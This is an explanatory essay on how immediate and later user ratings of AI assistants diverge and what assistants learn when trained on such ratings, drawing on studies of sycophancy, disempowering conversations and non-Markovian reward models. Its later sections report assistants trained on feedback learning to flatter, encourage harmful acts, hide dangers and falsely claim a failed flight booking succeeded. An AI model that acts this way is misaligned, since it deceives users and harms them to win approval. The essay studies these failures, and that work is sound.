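The evidence is better for ratings of particular experiences. *Offline Context Affects Online Reviews* (Brandes and Dover, 2022) combined 12 years of hotel bookings and reviews with weather records. On rainy days people wrote 6.5% more reviews, and their scores were 0.1 points lower. The rain came after the stay, so it can't have made the stay worse. But because rain also affected how many people wrote reviews, part of the lower average may come from different people writing them. Mood can make either rating less reliable, including the immediate one. A user who has just had good news may click thumbs-up whatever the quality of the response. Developers can ask about mood before asking for the rating, and spread their requests randomly over different days and hours.

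Emotions also fade, and unpleasant ones usually fade faster than pleasant ones. Psychologists call this the fading affect bias. A user who spent an hour arguing with an assistant about a broken spreadsheet may remember every exchange a month later but no longer feel annoyed. If she then rates the session higher, that rating is a poor record of how the hour felt, even though she remembers what happened. Replaying the session is a useful test because she can report both how she feels about it now and how she thinks she felt then.

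Adaptation often lowers ratings. A user may be amazed the first time an assistant drafts a difficult letter for her, but after six months of such letters she may look back on the first one as ordinary. Her later rating reflects her current expectations more than the first letter itself. To test for adaptation, the developer could show one old transcript to both experienced users and newcomers. If the two groups are otherwise similar and the experienced users rate it lower, they have probably got used to such replies.

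What people like can change too. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, and the effect was still there about three years later. A user who picks one of two drafts may come to like it more because she picked it. However, her choice may also have revealed a small preference that her first rating missed. To separate these explanations, a computer can choose a draft at random for some users. If only the people who chose for themselves come to like their draft more, choosing probably changed their preferences. If a preference really has changed, both ratings can be accurate reports from the same person at different times. (It is harder to know what to do when the assistant itself caused the change.)

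Recommender systems collect many ratings long after the experience, because new users often begin by rating films they saw years ago. In *Remembering the Stars?* (2012), Bollen, Graus and Willemsen reported that film ratings tend to move towards the middle of the scale as the time since viewing grows. A recommender that ignores this may treat a 5 from last night and a 4 from last year as a difference in taste, even if both viewers enjoyed the film equally. Fading emotion could explain the drift, as could forgetting or caution about giving an extreme score to a film one barely remembers.

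By contrast, *The Impact of Temporal Distance on Online Ratings* (2026) concluded that a delay between stay and review raised hotel ratings. It examined 753,806 reviews and ran a randomised experiment. It also concluded that the marginal effect of further delay first fell and then rose, so developers can't just adjust late ratings by a fixed amount per week to correct them.

Developers can measure how much ratings drift in their own product by asking users for a second rating after a fixed delay, such as a week. People don't always give the same answer twice, even when nothing has happened in between, so some users should get the second request after only ten minutes. If scores typically move by half a point in ten minutes and by a full point in a week, about half of the week's movement may be ordinary inconsistency.

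### Filling gaps in memory

In *Belief and Feeling*, Robinson and Clore (2002) proposed an accessibility model, in which people report their emotions using the most specific information they can still access. Someone asked how she feels right now can consult the feeling itself. Once the feeling has passed, she has to recall details of the episode. If she has forgotten those, she falls back on general beliefs about that kind of situation ("parties are fun") or about herself ("I'm a cheerful person").

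According to the accessibility model, a rating given long after an episode may draw on almost nothing from the episode itself. A user who sees herself as good with technology may report that she enjoyed last month's sessions with an assistant because she would expect to have enjoyed them. Under the peak-end rule, by contrast, people do remember something of the episode but give some moments too much weight.

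Robinson and Barrett (2009), in *Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion*, compared quicker and slower judgements of emotion in three studies with 69, 37 and 44 participants. They found evidence that self-esteem, a general belief about oneself, had influenced participants' reports, an effect they call "semantic infusion". The studies were small and concerned emotions in general, not ratings of a product.

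Retrospective ratings are less reliable when users fill gaps in their memory of a session with general beliefs about similar AI tools, and the problem grows with the delay. Rereading the transcript should reduce the influence of these beliefs, but it would also correct the peak-end error, in which users judge a session mainly by its most intense moment and its end. If ratings change after rereading, a developer therefore can't tell which problem was corrected. To check for the influence of beliefs, the developer could ask users before the session how much they usually enjoy such tools. If these answers predict late ratings better than they predict immediate ones, users are probably relying more on their beliefs as time passes.

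### Different uses of the scale

People differ in how they use rating scales, and the same person may use two scales differently. Leertouwer and colleagues compared students' daily reports with their later ratings of the whole fortnight. If some students had given higher numbers on the final questionnaire in general, their later ratings would have been too high for both positive and negative feelings. But the gap between daily and later ratings of positive feelings was almost unrelated to the gap for negative feelings (a correlation of −0.06), so a general tendency to use higher or lower numbers explains little of the disagreement in that group.

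The two ratings can also disagree because their scales have different numbers of options. *Extremity Bias in Online Reviews* (Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin, 2019) describes a comparison of review platforms in which ratings clustered at the extremes on all 12 platforms that used five-point scales. This was much less common on platforms with 10 or 20 points. A thumbs button has no middle option, so someone who thought a chat was all right has to overstate her opinion or not rate it. If she presses thumbs up and then gives the same chat 6 out of 10 a week later, the developer may think she has become less satisfied, when the second scale only let her answer more precisely. If the gap comes from how people use the scales, it is a reason to doubt the comparison rather than either rating. Using the same scale both times avoids this problem.

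### Who replies

The two average ratings can differ even if nobody changes their mind, because some users give only the first rating. Suppose 1,000 users rate a chat straight away and average 4.0 out of 5, but only 200 of them answer a survey a week later, and they average 3.4. If those 200 also averaged 3.4 the first time, the whole 0.6-point gap comes from the 800 who didn't reply.

Brandes and colleagues argue that forgetting helps decide who replies. People with a middling experience forget it sooner, so they have less time in which to write a review. In their model, a customer who hasn't yet written one does so in each period with probability r, and otherwise forgets the experience with probability φ and never writes. The share who eventually write is then

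r / (1 − (1 − r)(1 − φ)).

Suppose 100 people have extreme experiences and 100 have moderate ones, and r is 0.1 for everyone. If φ is 0.1 for the extreme group and 0.5 for the moderate group (invented values), about 53 people in the first group and 18 in the second will write a review. About three-quarters of the reviews will then describe extreme experiences, although only half of the experiences were extreme.

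The researchers tested this explanation with a European hotel-booking website. They randomly assigned customers to get an email asking for a review one, two, five or nine days after their trip. Customers who had received the email wrote 10% fewer extreme reviews, relative to moderate ones, than customers at the same point after their trip who hadn't yet received it. This fits the idea that the email reminded people of stays they would otherwise have forgotten. The researchers' model predicts that the email would have raised the share of extreme reviews if people wrote them mainly because they got more out of sharing them.

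The best time to ask is unsettled. Brandes and colleagues found no benefit from delaying the reminder. The American Marketing Association's *Asking for Customer Reviews at the Right Time* (2023) describes two randomised experiments with over 300,000 customers of online marketplaces and advises that sooner is not necessarily better. The day of the week matters too. *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews* (Bayerl and colleagues, 2025) found that people who are more prone to write negative reviews are more likely to write them at weekends. If a developer surveys Wednesday's users three days later, the request arrives on a Saturday, and the answers may be more negative just because of the day. A delay of exactly seven days avoids this problem by keeping the day of the week the same.

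When only some users respond, the set of ratings that represents users less well deserves less trust. That can be the immediate set, since most people never click a thumbs button. A first check is to compare only people who answered both times, but users whose plans went badly may be especially keen to answer the second survey, even if their first ratings were typical. A better check is to choose a small random sample and pay or remind its members until nearly all of them reply.

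### Being asked repeatedly

Asking users questions during a session can change the session, although continuous reporting made little difference in the film and cold-water studies. A user who has to say every five minutes whether she is enjoying herself may lose her train of thought, or notice for the first time that she is bored. This makes the momentary ratings weaker evidence about ordinary, uninterrupted use. The developer can test for this effect by sending the questions to a random half of users and comparing the two groups' ratings at the end of the session.

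### Telling the causes apart

Some of these tests work better together. Suppose users rated a reply 8 out of 10 on average just after the chat. A week later, the developer splits them at random into four groups. Half reread the chat and half don't, and within each half, some users learn that the reply contained a serious error. The table shows invented averages for their second rating.

| | Doesn't know about the error | Knows about the error |
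|---|---|---|
| Doesn't reread the chat | 7 | 5 |
| Rereads the chat | 8 | 5 |

Rereading raises the rating by one point among users who don't know about the error and doesn't change it among users who do. The share of the gap that comes from memory therefore depends on what else users have learned, so no single percentage would describe it. The next table lists a test for each cause and what the developer should conclude if the test is positive.

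| Cause | Diagnostic test | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion by memory | Replay the session for a random half before the later rating | Don't use the retrospective rating as a record of how the session felt |
| New information | Withhold the outcome from a random half | Don't use the immediate rating as a measure of how good the advice was |
| Different question or standard | Ask both questions at both times | Keep both ratings, as answers to different questions |
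| Mood when answering | Ask about mood first, and randomise the day and hour | Discount whichever rating the mood affected |
| Fading emotion | Replay the session, then ask about feelings then and now | Don't use the later rating as a record of past feeling |
| Adaptation | Show one transcript to experienced users and newcomers | Treat the later rating as evidence of current expectations |
| Altered preferences | Compare users' own choices with random ones, and re-rate after a fixed delay | Treat each rating as valid for its own time |
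| Beliefs filling gaps | Check whether beliefs stated beforehand predict late ratings better than immediate ones | Ask sooner, or replay the session first |
| Different use of the scale | Use the same scale both times | Don't compare the original scores directly |
| Selective response | Compare the same people, and pursue a small random sample | Discount the less representative set of ratings |
| Repeated asking | Send prompts to a random half and compare final ratings | Don't assume the momentary ratings describe uninterrupted use |

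## What studies of AI assistants show about ratings and later judgement

Hardly any researchers have had people rate the same chat with an AI assistant both immediately and some time later. Liang and colleagues did, in a user study covered in the section on asking for feedback after the consequences are known. Most others compare an immediate rating with something else.

| What researchers compare the rating with | What a mismatch can show | What it leaves open |
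|---|---|---|
| Signs of harm in the transcript | Users approve of some chats that may hurt them | Whether they still approve once they notice |
| Beliefs and intentions straight after the chat | A well-liked reply can also make someone act worse | Whether she acts on the intention |
| Ratings of later sessions | The appeal of an assistant wears off or grows | How she now sees the first session |
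| A choice between assistants | People pick an assistant for reasons other than its advice | Whether they would pick it again after months |
| The quality of finished work | A less popular tool can produce better work | Whether users would value the tool more if they knew |

### Thumbs-up for risky conversations

Sharma and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude by "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation could lead a user to believe something false, hand a moral judgement over to the assistant, or let it make a decision that should reflect the user's own values. The most common severe cases, those with potential for false beliefs, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

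The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, chats with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-ups than the sample as a whole, and the pattern held across topics. OpenAI used the same kind of rating in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

In some chats, the harm seemed, from the transcript, to have already happened. The share of thumbs-ups was still above average when users appeared to have taken on a false belief, but well below average when they appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs.

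The method accounts for some of the low ratings, even though they look like users changing their minds after being hurt. The classifiers could often recognise these two harms only because the user had expressed regret in the chat. A group selected partly for complaining will include many thumbs-downs and miss users who regretted something without telling Claude.

The regrets are still informative. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or helped them write, often to a romantic interest, a relative or a former partner. Many said they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Any thumbs-down they gave after saying so was a hindsight rating, because they had already seen how the recipient reacted.

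Another group of about 50 users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Most still believed the theories, so a survey a month later might have found them just as satisfied.

This evidence is observational. People who come to an assistant for reassurance may be easier to please in general, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow users over time. Still, the data show that developers can't rely on thumbs-down clicks to find this kind of harm.

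Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering replies, as users had. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering replies changed little as the sets grew. Anthropic had trained the reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but that wasn't enough to make it filter out disempowering ones. The experiment doesn't show how a reward model trained on clicks alone would behave.

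### Flattering advice about a quarrel

An experiment can separate the effect of a reply from the kind of person who asks for it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Science* in 2026. They first showed that flattery is common by giving 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

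In the first experiment, 804 people read about a dispute of this kind and imagined themselves as the person at fault. Half then read an AI reply that took their side, and the other half read one that agreed with the human verdict. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant.

People rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality in both experiments. They also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again. After discussing a real conflict with it, people were 25% more convinced that they had been right (about one point on a seven-point scale) and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (about half a point). Both effects were more than twice as large in the imagined disputes.

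KIOS's *AI's a suck up*, a radio report on the *Science* version, adds that participants wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. Cheng told the reporter that people who had talked to the affirming AI "became more self-centered". In the transcripts, that AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain this.

Because the researchers assigned the assistants at random, the flattery must have caused both the better ratings and the weaker wish to make up. It is less certain that the second effect was harmful in the real conflicts, because nobody outside the chat judged who was at fault, and a participant who was in the right may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes don't have this problem, but they didn't put a participant's real friendship at risk.

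All the measures come from a single sitting, so the experiments can't show whether people later thought less of the advice. They might not have, because someone who leaves the chat more convinced that she was right has no reason to rate the advice lower unless something else, such as a friend who stops calling, changes her mind.

The size of the effect may also depend on the comparison. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people discuss a conflict in one conversation with either a sycophantic assistant or one that took no side. The sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, the other group read a reply that told them they were wrong, so part of the difference may come from the criticism.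 The two teams also asked different questions, and a person can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

### Three or four weeks of use

In their three-week main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

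After each session, people who used the sycophantic assistant felt better and more understood than those who used the neutral one, and rated the conversation as more helpful. Over the three weeks, they felt increasingly understood, though their helpfulness ratings did not rise. A developer who looked only at these scores would have judged the product successful.

The same people were slightly less satisfied with their real-world interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 on average, against 5.70 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues think friends and family compared less well because being understood by the assistant was easy. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic chat led participants to expect that being understood by a friend, partner or relative would take more effort, though this effect was also small.

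The drop in satisfaction is less than a fifth of a point, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main one. They did not find several other possible harms. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group, felt about as well understood by them, and showed no less intellectual humility, and the groups did not differ in emotional well-being. Three weeks of flattery had at most a mild effect on these measures, and the trial can't show whether the effect would grow over a year.

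*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the AI warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a friendship. After each session, participants rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful the AI had been.

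In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the distant ones rose by 0.19. Emotional conversations also started out more engaging than political ones, but were no more engaging when averaged over the month.

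Participants, however, rated the warm and distant versions almost equally helpful, and the difference between them did not change reliably during the month. In this trial, a developer who asked on the first day how helpful the AI was, rather than how engaging, would have got an answer that still held four weeks later, without having to wait.

While the warm versions became less engaging, people grew more attached to them. Those using a relationship-seeking version reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and the gap widened during the month. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking". In the first section's terms, decision utility was diverging from experienced utility. The separation was only partial, because people still found the warm versions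 more engaging at the end.

Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people talked to the AI only once in the month. Daily use did not discernibly improve psychosocial health.

One result differed between the two trials. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt more understood as the weeks went on, while Kirk and colleagues' participants felt less understood. This may be because everyone in the first group asked for personal advice, but some in the second discussed government policy. Kirk and colleagues also measured feeling understood and feeling connected to the AI together. Two trials are too few to show which pattern is typical.

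In both trials, people rated a new session each time, and nobody asked them in week four to rate the first chat again. The falling scores are therefore evidence of adaptation, but they don't show that memory or new information changed anyone's judgement of an earlier chat. They still matter to developers who test a new assistant on people who use it only once, because those people will overstate how much regular users will enjoy its warmth.

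In a UK AI Security Institute study of personal advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), participants talked to an AI for 20 minutes and afterwards reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships, according to *Tailored to you* (2026). Sharma and colleagues note that the study found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. The advice may still have been good, since even a good suggestion about sleep or a difficult colleague may be too small to change how someone feels about life. But if users followed advice that did little for them, a developer shouldn't count following it as proof that it worked. People don't follow all advice, though. *Tailored to you* also cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications.

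### Choosing an assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 participants choose between a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. Participants first discussed a personal situation with each assistant for three turns, in random order and under the names Model A, B and C. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected from random picking.

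People who picked it were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging assistant more often praised its objectivity. So the majority chose by how the conversation felt, but 45.4% wanted something else, even after a chat too short for the advice to have consequences.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) comes closer to showing how much flattery people want than either this experiment or the longer trial, because it used four versions of the same model. One had no special instructions. The "objective" version had instructions to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. A "soft" sycophantic version supported the user but could still point out mistakes, and a "hard" one agreed even when that made its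 answers less accurate.

The researchers tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version and rated it on five-point scales. Another 198 people each got feedback from one version on two emails, and an AI grader scored the emails from 0 to 5 before and after revision.

| Version | Correct after pushback | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective | Improvement in emails |
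|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | 0.34 |
| No instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Soft sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Hard sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

People liked the objective version least, but they did not rate the two sycophantic versions higher than the ordinary model. Kirk and colleagues found a similar limit to warmth, since moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most popular. The sycophantic assistant in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment took the user's side about as often as commercial assistants do. These studies are good evidence that people prefer the usual amount of agreement to a plainer assistant, but much weaker evidence that they want more.

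Naveed and Fain call their result an "accuracy-approval gap", but the raters can't have been rewarding wrong answers. They never saw the factual test, and the policies they discussed, such as a four-day working week, have no agreed right answer. They may have disliked being contradicted by the objective version, or just its tone, since the instructions changed both at once.

The objective version had modest effects on participants. They changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions. They came away less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, against 3.6% with the ordinary model, but the overall difference between versions was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests. Losing some confidence on a contested question may be good, but nobody asked participants whether they were glad of it. The emails improved with every version, and their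 final quality did not differ significantly between versions, so the more agreeable assistants did no measurable harm on this task.

### Better essays from a less popular tool

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of people giving low ratings to something that helped them. In this Microsoft Research trial, 297 workers wrote two professional briefs with an AI. For the first brief, about half used a scaffold, a set of panels that made them state their goal, their reader and the parts of the task before the AI wrote a draft. The others used an ordinary chat window. Everyone wrote the second brief without the scaffold.

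An AI judge that saw the text without formatting scored the scaffold group's first briefs 0.09 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4. Human raters scored a sample of 107 briefs from both tasks and put the gap on the first brief at 0.44 points, but they saw the original formatting, and the scaffolded briefs had more headings. The scaffold group was still ahead on the second brief and gave the AI clearer instructions, so some of the benefit lasted after the panels were gone.

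Immediately after the first brief, the scaffold group rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale than the other group. They also felt less in control and reported a higher mental load (4.71 versus 3.96 out of 10). A company that chose between the two designs on user ratings would have dropped the scaffold design, even though it produced better work.

The low ratings weren't necessarily a mistake. The first brief took about 28 minutes with the scaffold and 16 without. Someone who spends 12 more minutes on a slightly better document may reasonably call the tool less helpful, particularly if she doesn't care much about the document. Many may not have cared, since 40% of all participants pasted the instructions straight into the chat in the second task, despite a £20 bonus for the best briefs. Participants also couldn't compare their brief with the one they would have written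 without the scaffold, so their ratings may reflect the extra time but not the improvement in the brief.

About three days later, Kewenig and colleagues tested what the participants remembered, but didn't ask them about the scaffold a second time. Of the 159 who replied, 65% of the scaffold group could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, because nearly half the participants didn't reply and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

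Kewenig and colleagues cite research in which students learned more from active lessons than from lectures but rated the lectures higher. They also cite a study in which experienced programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In both cases, people seem to have judged their progress by how easy the work felt.

### When the pleasant tool also did more good

Effort alone is not a sign of benefit. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026), 401 people spent at least 15 minutes writing about what they were grateful for, in either a private reflection or a letter to someone. Such exercises tend to improve mood a little. One version of the AI suggested words and sentences to continue the text (co-writing), and the other only asked questions, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby.

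People rated the co-writing version as easier and more pleasant to use than the version with questions. The balance of positive over negative feelings improved only with co-writing, while life satisfaction and gratitude rose about equally with both. A developer who chose by user ratings would have picked the version that improved mood more.

Enjoyment and benefit were more likely to agree in this study than in the Microsoft trial. The exercise was meant to make people feel better, so enjoying the tool was nearly the same as benefiting from it, and the researchers measured both within minutes of each other. Every participant had some help from an AI, so the study can't show whether either version was better than writing alone.

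Co-writing had one drawback. People who used it to write a private reflection gave themselves about 22 points less credit for the text, on a slider between "Me" and "AI", than those who had answered questions. Co-writing users who accepted more suggestions liked the system more but felt less in control of what they had written. This may not matter for a private fifteen-minute exercise, but it could matter more to someone who sends the letter and is later thanked for sentences she didn't write.

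## What a system learns when each rating is its reward

Most of these studies compared finished assistants. When a developer trains an assistant on ratings, what it learns depends heavily on how the developer turns a user's experience into a number.

### Three sessions

Suppose a user reports her enjoyment every minute, from 0 (neutral) to 10, during three sessions with an assistant. The figures are invented.

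| Session | Enjoyment in each minute | Sum | Mean | Peak-end score | Sum after subtracting 5.5 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 | 6 | 6 | 2.5 |
| B | 3, 3, 9, 3, 8 | 26 | 5.2 | 8.5 | −1.5 |
| C | 5 for ten minutes | 50 | 5 | 5 | −5 |

Session C has the highest sum because it lasted twice as long, although every minute of A was better than any minute of C. Session A has the highest mean. Session B has by far the highest peak-end score (the average of its best minute and its last), although the user's rating was 3 for most of the session.

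The plain sum leaves out what the user could otherwise have done with her time. Suppose she would have read a novel, which she enjoys at 5.5 points a minute. Session A then gave her 2.5 points more than five minutes of reading would have, while B gave her 1.5 points less and C 5 points less than reading for as long as each session lasted.

This ranking depends on what else she could have done with the time. If the alternative would have given her v units of enjoyment a minute, A beats C when 30 − 5v is greater than 50 − 10v, which is when v is above 4. For someone stuck on a train with nothing to read, v may be below 4, which would make C, the ten-minute session, the better one. A developer rarely knows v, which differs between users and times of day.

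A sum of ratings only makes sense if the scale's zero is in the right place. On a scale from 1 to 7, even a miserable minute adds a point, so extending a session always raises its total. Subtracting 5.5 from every minute's rating moves the zero to 5.5. This can change which session has the highest total, but not which has the highest mean or peak-end score.

### What each score rewards

An assistant trained on the plain sum gets more reward for every extra minute the user finds better than neutral. It could learn to ask one more question, spread an answer over several messages, or promise something interesting later. If the developer subtracts the value of the user's time, prolonging the session increases the reward only when the extra minutes are better than what she would have done instead.

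The mean has almost the opposite effect. A sixth minute rated 5 would lower session A's mean from 6 to 5.83, even though the user enjoyed that minute. An assistant trained on the mean gets more reward by ending the session while she is enjoying herself most, whether or not she has what she came for.

Peak-end scores leave out most of the session. All three minutes rated 3 in session B could drop to 0 and the score would still be 8.5. The assistant scores well by creating one high point, such as lavish praise for the user's idea, and then closing pleasantly. It scores even better by stopping at the high point, since session B would have scored 9 if it had ended after the third minute. But real users' later ratings follow the session's average about as closely as they follow the peak and the end, so training on those ratings would probably reward a mixture of steady quality and a strong peak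 and ending.

When users rate a session immediately, the assistant also gains from making a good impression before they learn the outcome. Suppose the assistant fails to book a user's flight. She will probably rate the session higher if the assistant says it booked the flight than if it admits it couldn't, until she gets to the airport and finds she has no booking. If the developer collects the rating when the chat closes, training rewards the false claim.

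### Why a retrospective rating isn't a sum of steps

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually work with a reward for each step and try to maximise the total. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, write this assumption out. They model the value of a trajectory, the whole sequence of situations and actions, as a sum of rewards for its steps:

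G = Σ R(s_t, a_t).

Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the system's action, and R is the reward for that step. When a trajectory's value has to be divided among its steps, it is spread evenly, because the steps responsible for it can't be known beforehand.

A rating that follows the peak-end rule doesn't fit this formula. Raising the first minute of session B from 3 to 9 leaves the score at 8.5, since the session already has a peak of 9. In a session of 3, 3, 3, 3, 8, the same change raises the score from 8 to 8.5. If each minute's reward were independent of the others, the change would raise the score by the same amount in both sessions. The mean has a milder form of this problem, because a minute counts for a fifth of a five-minute session but only a tenth of a ten-minute one.

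Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed a more general formula:

G = Σ R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), where h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t).

The new term, h, is a hidden state that serves as a running memory of the earlier events that affect the rater's judgement. The rule δ updates it at each step. Rewards that depend only on the current situation and action are "Markovian", so rewards that also depend on this memory are "non-Markovian".

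For a peak-end score, the memory has to hold the best minute so far and the running score. In session B, the running score after each minute is 3, 3, 9, 6 and 8.5. If each minute's reward is the change in the running score, the rewards are 3, 0, 6, −3 and 2.5, which add up to the final score of 8.5. The user enjoyed the second and fourth minutes equally, but the second has a reward of 0 and the fourth has a reward of −3 because it follows the high point in the third minute.

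Early and colleagues tested their approach on five simulated control tasks. In one, an agent earned points in a treasure zone only if it had already picked up a key, but the reward model received only the agent's position. A program scored each attempt as a whole, and the reward model had to estimate how much each step contributed to that score. A model without memory predicted the total scores with a mean squared error of 7.76. The design that did best on average across the tasks, a neural network with memory, had an error of 0.39.

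The researchers then trained new agents on the rewards each model had learned. Agents trained with the best design came closest to matching agents given the true rewards and the hidden information, and outperformed them in two tasks. The design also tolerated mistakes in the scores. On almost every measure, it did better than the memoryless model did with correct scores until the researchers shuffled at least 30% of its scores.

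Programs produced all the scores, and none of the tasks involved a peak-end rating. The experiments are good evidence that a model given one score per attempt can learn how the score depends on what happened during the attempt, when that rule is simple and consistent. People's memories of an evening are neither simple nor consistent, and Early and colleagues left tests with human raters to future work.

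### Modelling a bias doesn't remove it

Early and colleagues describe how their method might be used with real ratings. A company could train a holiday-planning agent on its customers' star ratings, and the hidden state would capture the customers' biases, possibly including the peak-end rule. The agent could then spend most of the budget on a few key moments, because those raise future ratings most.

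This reward model would predict ratings accurately, and so reproduce their bias. If the user in the example rates by peak and end, the model will predict that she rates session B highest, and an agent trained on it will give her more sessions like B. Early and colleagues ask whether an agent should maximise the rating with or without the bias, and leave the answer to others. They think the reward model has to represent the bias either way, which makes sense because developers need to model the bias before they can remove it.

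Subtracting it is difficult. Early and colleagues point out that the hidden state could be something in the rater's mind or something in the world that only the rater noticed, and the mathematics is the same for both. The user may rate session B highest because she has forgotten the dull minutes, or because she remembers them perfectly and thinks they were worth sitting through for the idea she had in the third minute. Her ratings alone can't show which is true.

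Chat assistants have one advantage over the agents in these tasks because their input usually includes the earlier messages. A reward model that processes the whole conversation can account for a high point twenty messages back without a separate memory. But the conversation doesn't record how the user felt at the time unless she wrote about it.

Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) later studied the same kind of rating more formally in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*. In their setup, a person gives each complete attempt a single score on a scale with several levels. They prove that, under their assumptions, the system's average shortfall from the best possible behaviour shrinks towards zero as it makes more attempts.

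Those assumptions are demanding. The designer has to supply the features of an attempt that determine its score, and if they leave out "best minute", the method can't learn that it matters. The best behaviour may also depend on everything that has happened so far, and computing it becomes impractical for long attempts. Elahi and colleagues therefore suggest searching for behaviour that depends only on the current situation. Their tests, like those of Early and colleagues, are simulations.

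People's judgements also differ from a simple sum of rewards in other ways. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a 2022 finding about how people choose between two short stretches of behaviour. The difference in regret, meaning how far each stretch fell short of the best available behaviour, predicted their choices better than the difference in total reward. A user might similarly mark down a pleasant session because the assistant missed an obvious chance to help.

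### A correct sum can still go wrong

A system can misjudge an experience even when its reward is a sum. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) had a small neural network evaluate two paths of ten steps. The steady path gave 2 points at every step. The uneven path gave 10 points at the third step, 6 at the last and none at the others. With a slight discount for later points, the steady path was worth 16.05 and the uneven one 12.81, but under some settings the network assigned a higher value to the uneven one.

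The error appeared at intermediate values of a setting that controls how far back the learner spreads credit for a reward. According to the researchers, a large reward causes a large change in the network, which also raises its estimate for the start of the path because the network uses the same weights to evaluate every step. The error disappeared when they switched to RMSprop, a training method that scales down unusually large changes.

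Veselý and colleagues suggest that people's peak-end ratings might come from a similar limitation in the brain. One toy task is very weak evidence for that. The peak also came early, and their training formula gives early steps more weight, so the result may depend on the timing of the large reward as well as its size. Developers normally train large language models with methods that rescale changes in a similar way, so this fault may matter little for assistants.

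### Training on simulated thumbs

The false flight booking comes from an experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even then, on immediate ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

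| Setting | What raised the ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chats | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky choice | The user trying the risky thing and enjoying it | Leave out the dangers |
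| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

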